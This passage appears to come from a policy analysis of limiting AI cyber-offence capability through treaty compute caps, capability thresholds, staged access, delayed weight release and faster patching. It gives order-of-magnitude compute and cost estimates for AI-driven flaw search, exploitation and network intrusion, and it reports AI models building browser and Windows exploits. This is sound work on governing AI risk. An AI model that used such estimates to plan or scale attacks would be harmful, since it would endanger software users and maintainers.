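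That is why the MIRI draft also restricts research. If the restrictions reduced r from 3 to 1.5, a tenfold gap would last 5.7 years. Without such restrictions, a treaty meant to keep a capability out of reach would have to keep lowering its cap. With r at 3, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would need to fall to 10^23 in about two years, and eventually ordinary consumer computers would be powerful enough to train a model with that capability.

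The formula also applies only to skills that no released model has. Reproducing GLM-5.3's basic training from scratch under a 10^24 cap would take between ten months (r = 10) and 1.7 years (r = 3) of progress, but an attacker would download the model instead.

### What compute outside a treaty would gain

For most of the four tasks, a state would gain little from training a model in breach of a treaty, because public models can already do much of what those tasks require. The table gives order-of-magnitude estimates for a model with 40 billion active parameters.

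| Task | Compute needed | Main advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 10^19 FLOP or less, to fine-tune a public model | Almost none |
| Search | 10^21 to 10^22, to run a public model on many targets | Over defenders who have not searched their own code |
| Exploitation with a public model | About 10^20 per exploit | Over defenders who have not patched |
| Exploitation beyond public models | Perhaps 10^23 to 10^24 of further training | Over defenders and other states |
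| Intrusion into weakly defended networks | About 10^19 per attempt | Over defenders |
| Intrusion into hardened networks | Probably 10^25 or more of new training | Over defenders and states without such a model |

The search figure allows for about a thousand runs of 100 million tokens each, which take 8 × 10^21 FLOP in total. The figure for exploiting a flaw with a public model is based on the cost of each successful Firefox attack, roughly $1,000. At GLM-5.2's price of $46 per 100 million tokens, that buys about 2 billion tokens, or 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP. The figures for going beyond public models are much less certain, since the developers of the best models have not published their own figures.

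Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could perform 10^22 operations in a week and 10^24 in two years. A state could therefore run a large search for software flaws with 10^22 operations of undeclared compute. The search would give it an advantage over whoever maintains the software, but no lasting advantage over other states, because they can run the same public model.

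Breaking the cap matters more if it produces a model that others lack. On the capability scale in Ho and colleagues' paper, ten times as much training compute adds about 0.39 units. That is about eight months of progress at the frontier's recent pace, or 1.3 years at the slower pace they estimate for fixed compute. A state that exceeded the cap tenfold might therefore lead compliant states by about a year.

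A year could matter a great deal if it included a jump in capability like the one in the "Zero Energy" results, though it would matter less against defenders who had used the existing models well. Large states already employ skilled hackers, so a better model would probably add speed and volume more than entirely new abilities.

A cap on new training would also leave states unequal. American companies hold closed models that are well ahead of public ones at exploiting vulnerabilities, and a cap would let them keep that lead for longer. Countries without such models might therefore refuse to sign, or ask for access to the models as a condition of signing.

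### Other ways to reduce the risk

Governments and developers can also base limits on a model's performance in cyber tests. OpenAI has two such thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model is High if it can automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws. It is Critical if it can build working zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on whether the model would cause additional severe harm. Anterola and colleagues point out that Anthropic's February 2026 policy has no cyber threshold.

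They propose converting these definitions into expected harm:

expected harm = attacks per year × chance of success × harm per success.

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attacks of one kind each year, 2 per cent succeed, and each success costs $1 million, for an expected harm of $20 million. If a model raises the number of attacks to 3,000 and the success rate to 4 per cent, the expected harm rises by $100 million to $120 million. Anterola and colleagues multiply this increase by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. If the factor were 0.2 for release to vetted users and 3 for published weights, the model would add $20 million in the first case and $300 million in the second. These numbers are invented, and Anterola and colleagues stress that their own inputs are also illustrative.

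A threshold based on cyber capability would catch an efficient model that a compute threshold misses. GLM-5.3 may well fall below the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold even though it can attack a current browser. However, developers can test a model's capability only after at least some of its training. The results also depend on the test. A model that gets too few tokens or an unsuitable scaffold can look safe, and a cyber range that no model could finish in the summer may be trivial by the winter. Regulators could combine the two thresholds, using compute to decide which models need early testing and the test results to decide what developers may do with them.

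Conditions on releasing weights are most useful just after a test like this, because nobody can recall the weights once they are public. Axios reports that Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. Fixing widely used software takes much longer than that. A longer delay would help more, but only if every developer near the frontier accepted it, since attackers need just one good public model.

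Staged access gives defenders a model before the public gets it. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, and its partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. GLM-5.3 arrived about five months after the programme began. A compute cap could lengthen such a head start by slowing the developers who are catching up. But users remain exposed to the flaws that defenders find until maintainers fix them and users install the fixes.

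Faster patching helps defend against attacks using any model, including those already public. It has become more urgent because models can use patches to find flaws and build exploits. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview built 8 working exploits from 18 recent Firefox patches and 8 complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows. For Windows, it had no source code and worked from the compiled program. Keeping a fix's source code private therefore gives limited protection once the update is released.

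Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, moving them from test versions to users sooner, and not publishing fixes together for flaws that an attacker could combine. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. GLM-5.3's fastest Firefox attack took 12 hours, so even a weekly schedule can leave attackers several days to use it.
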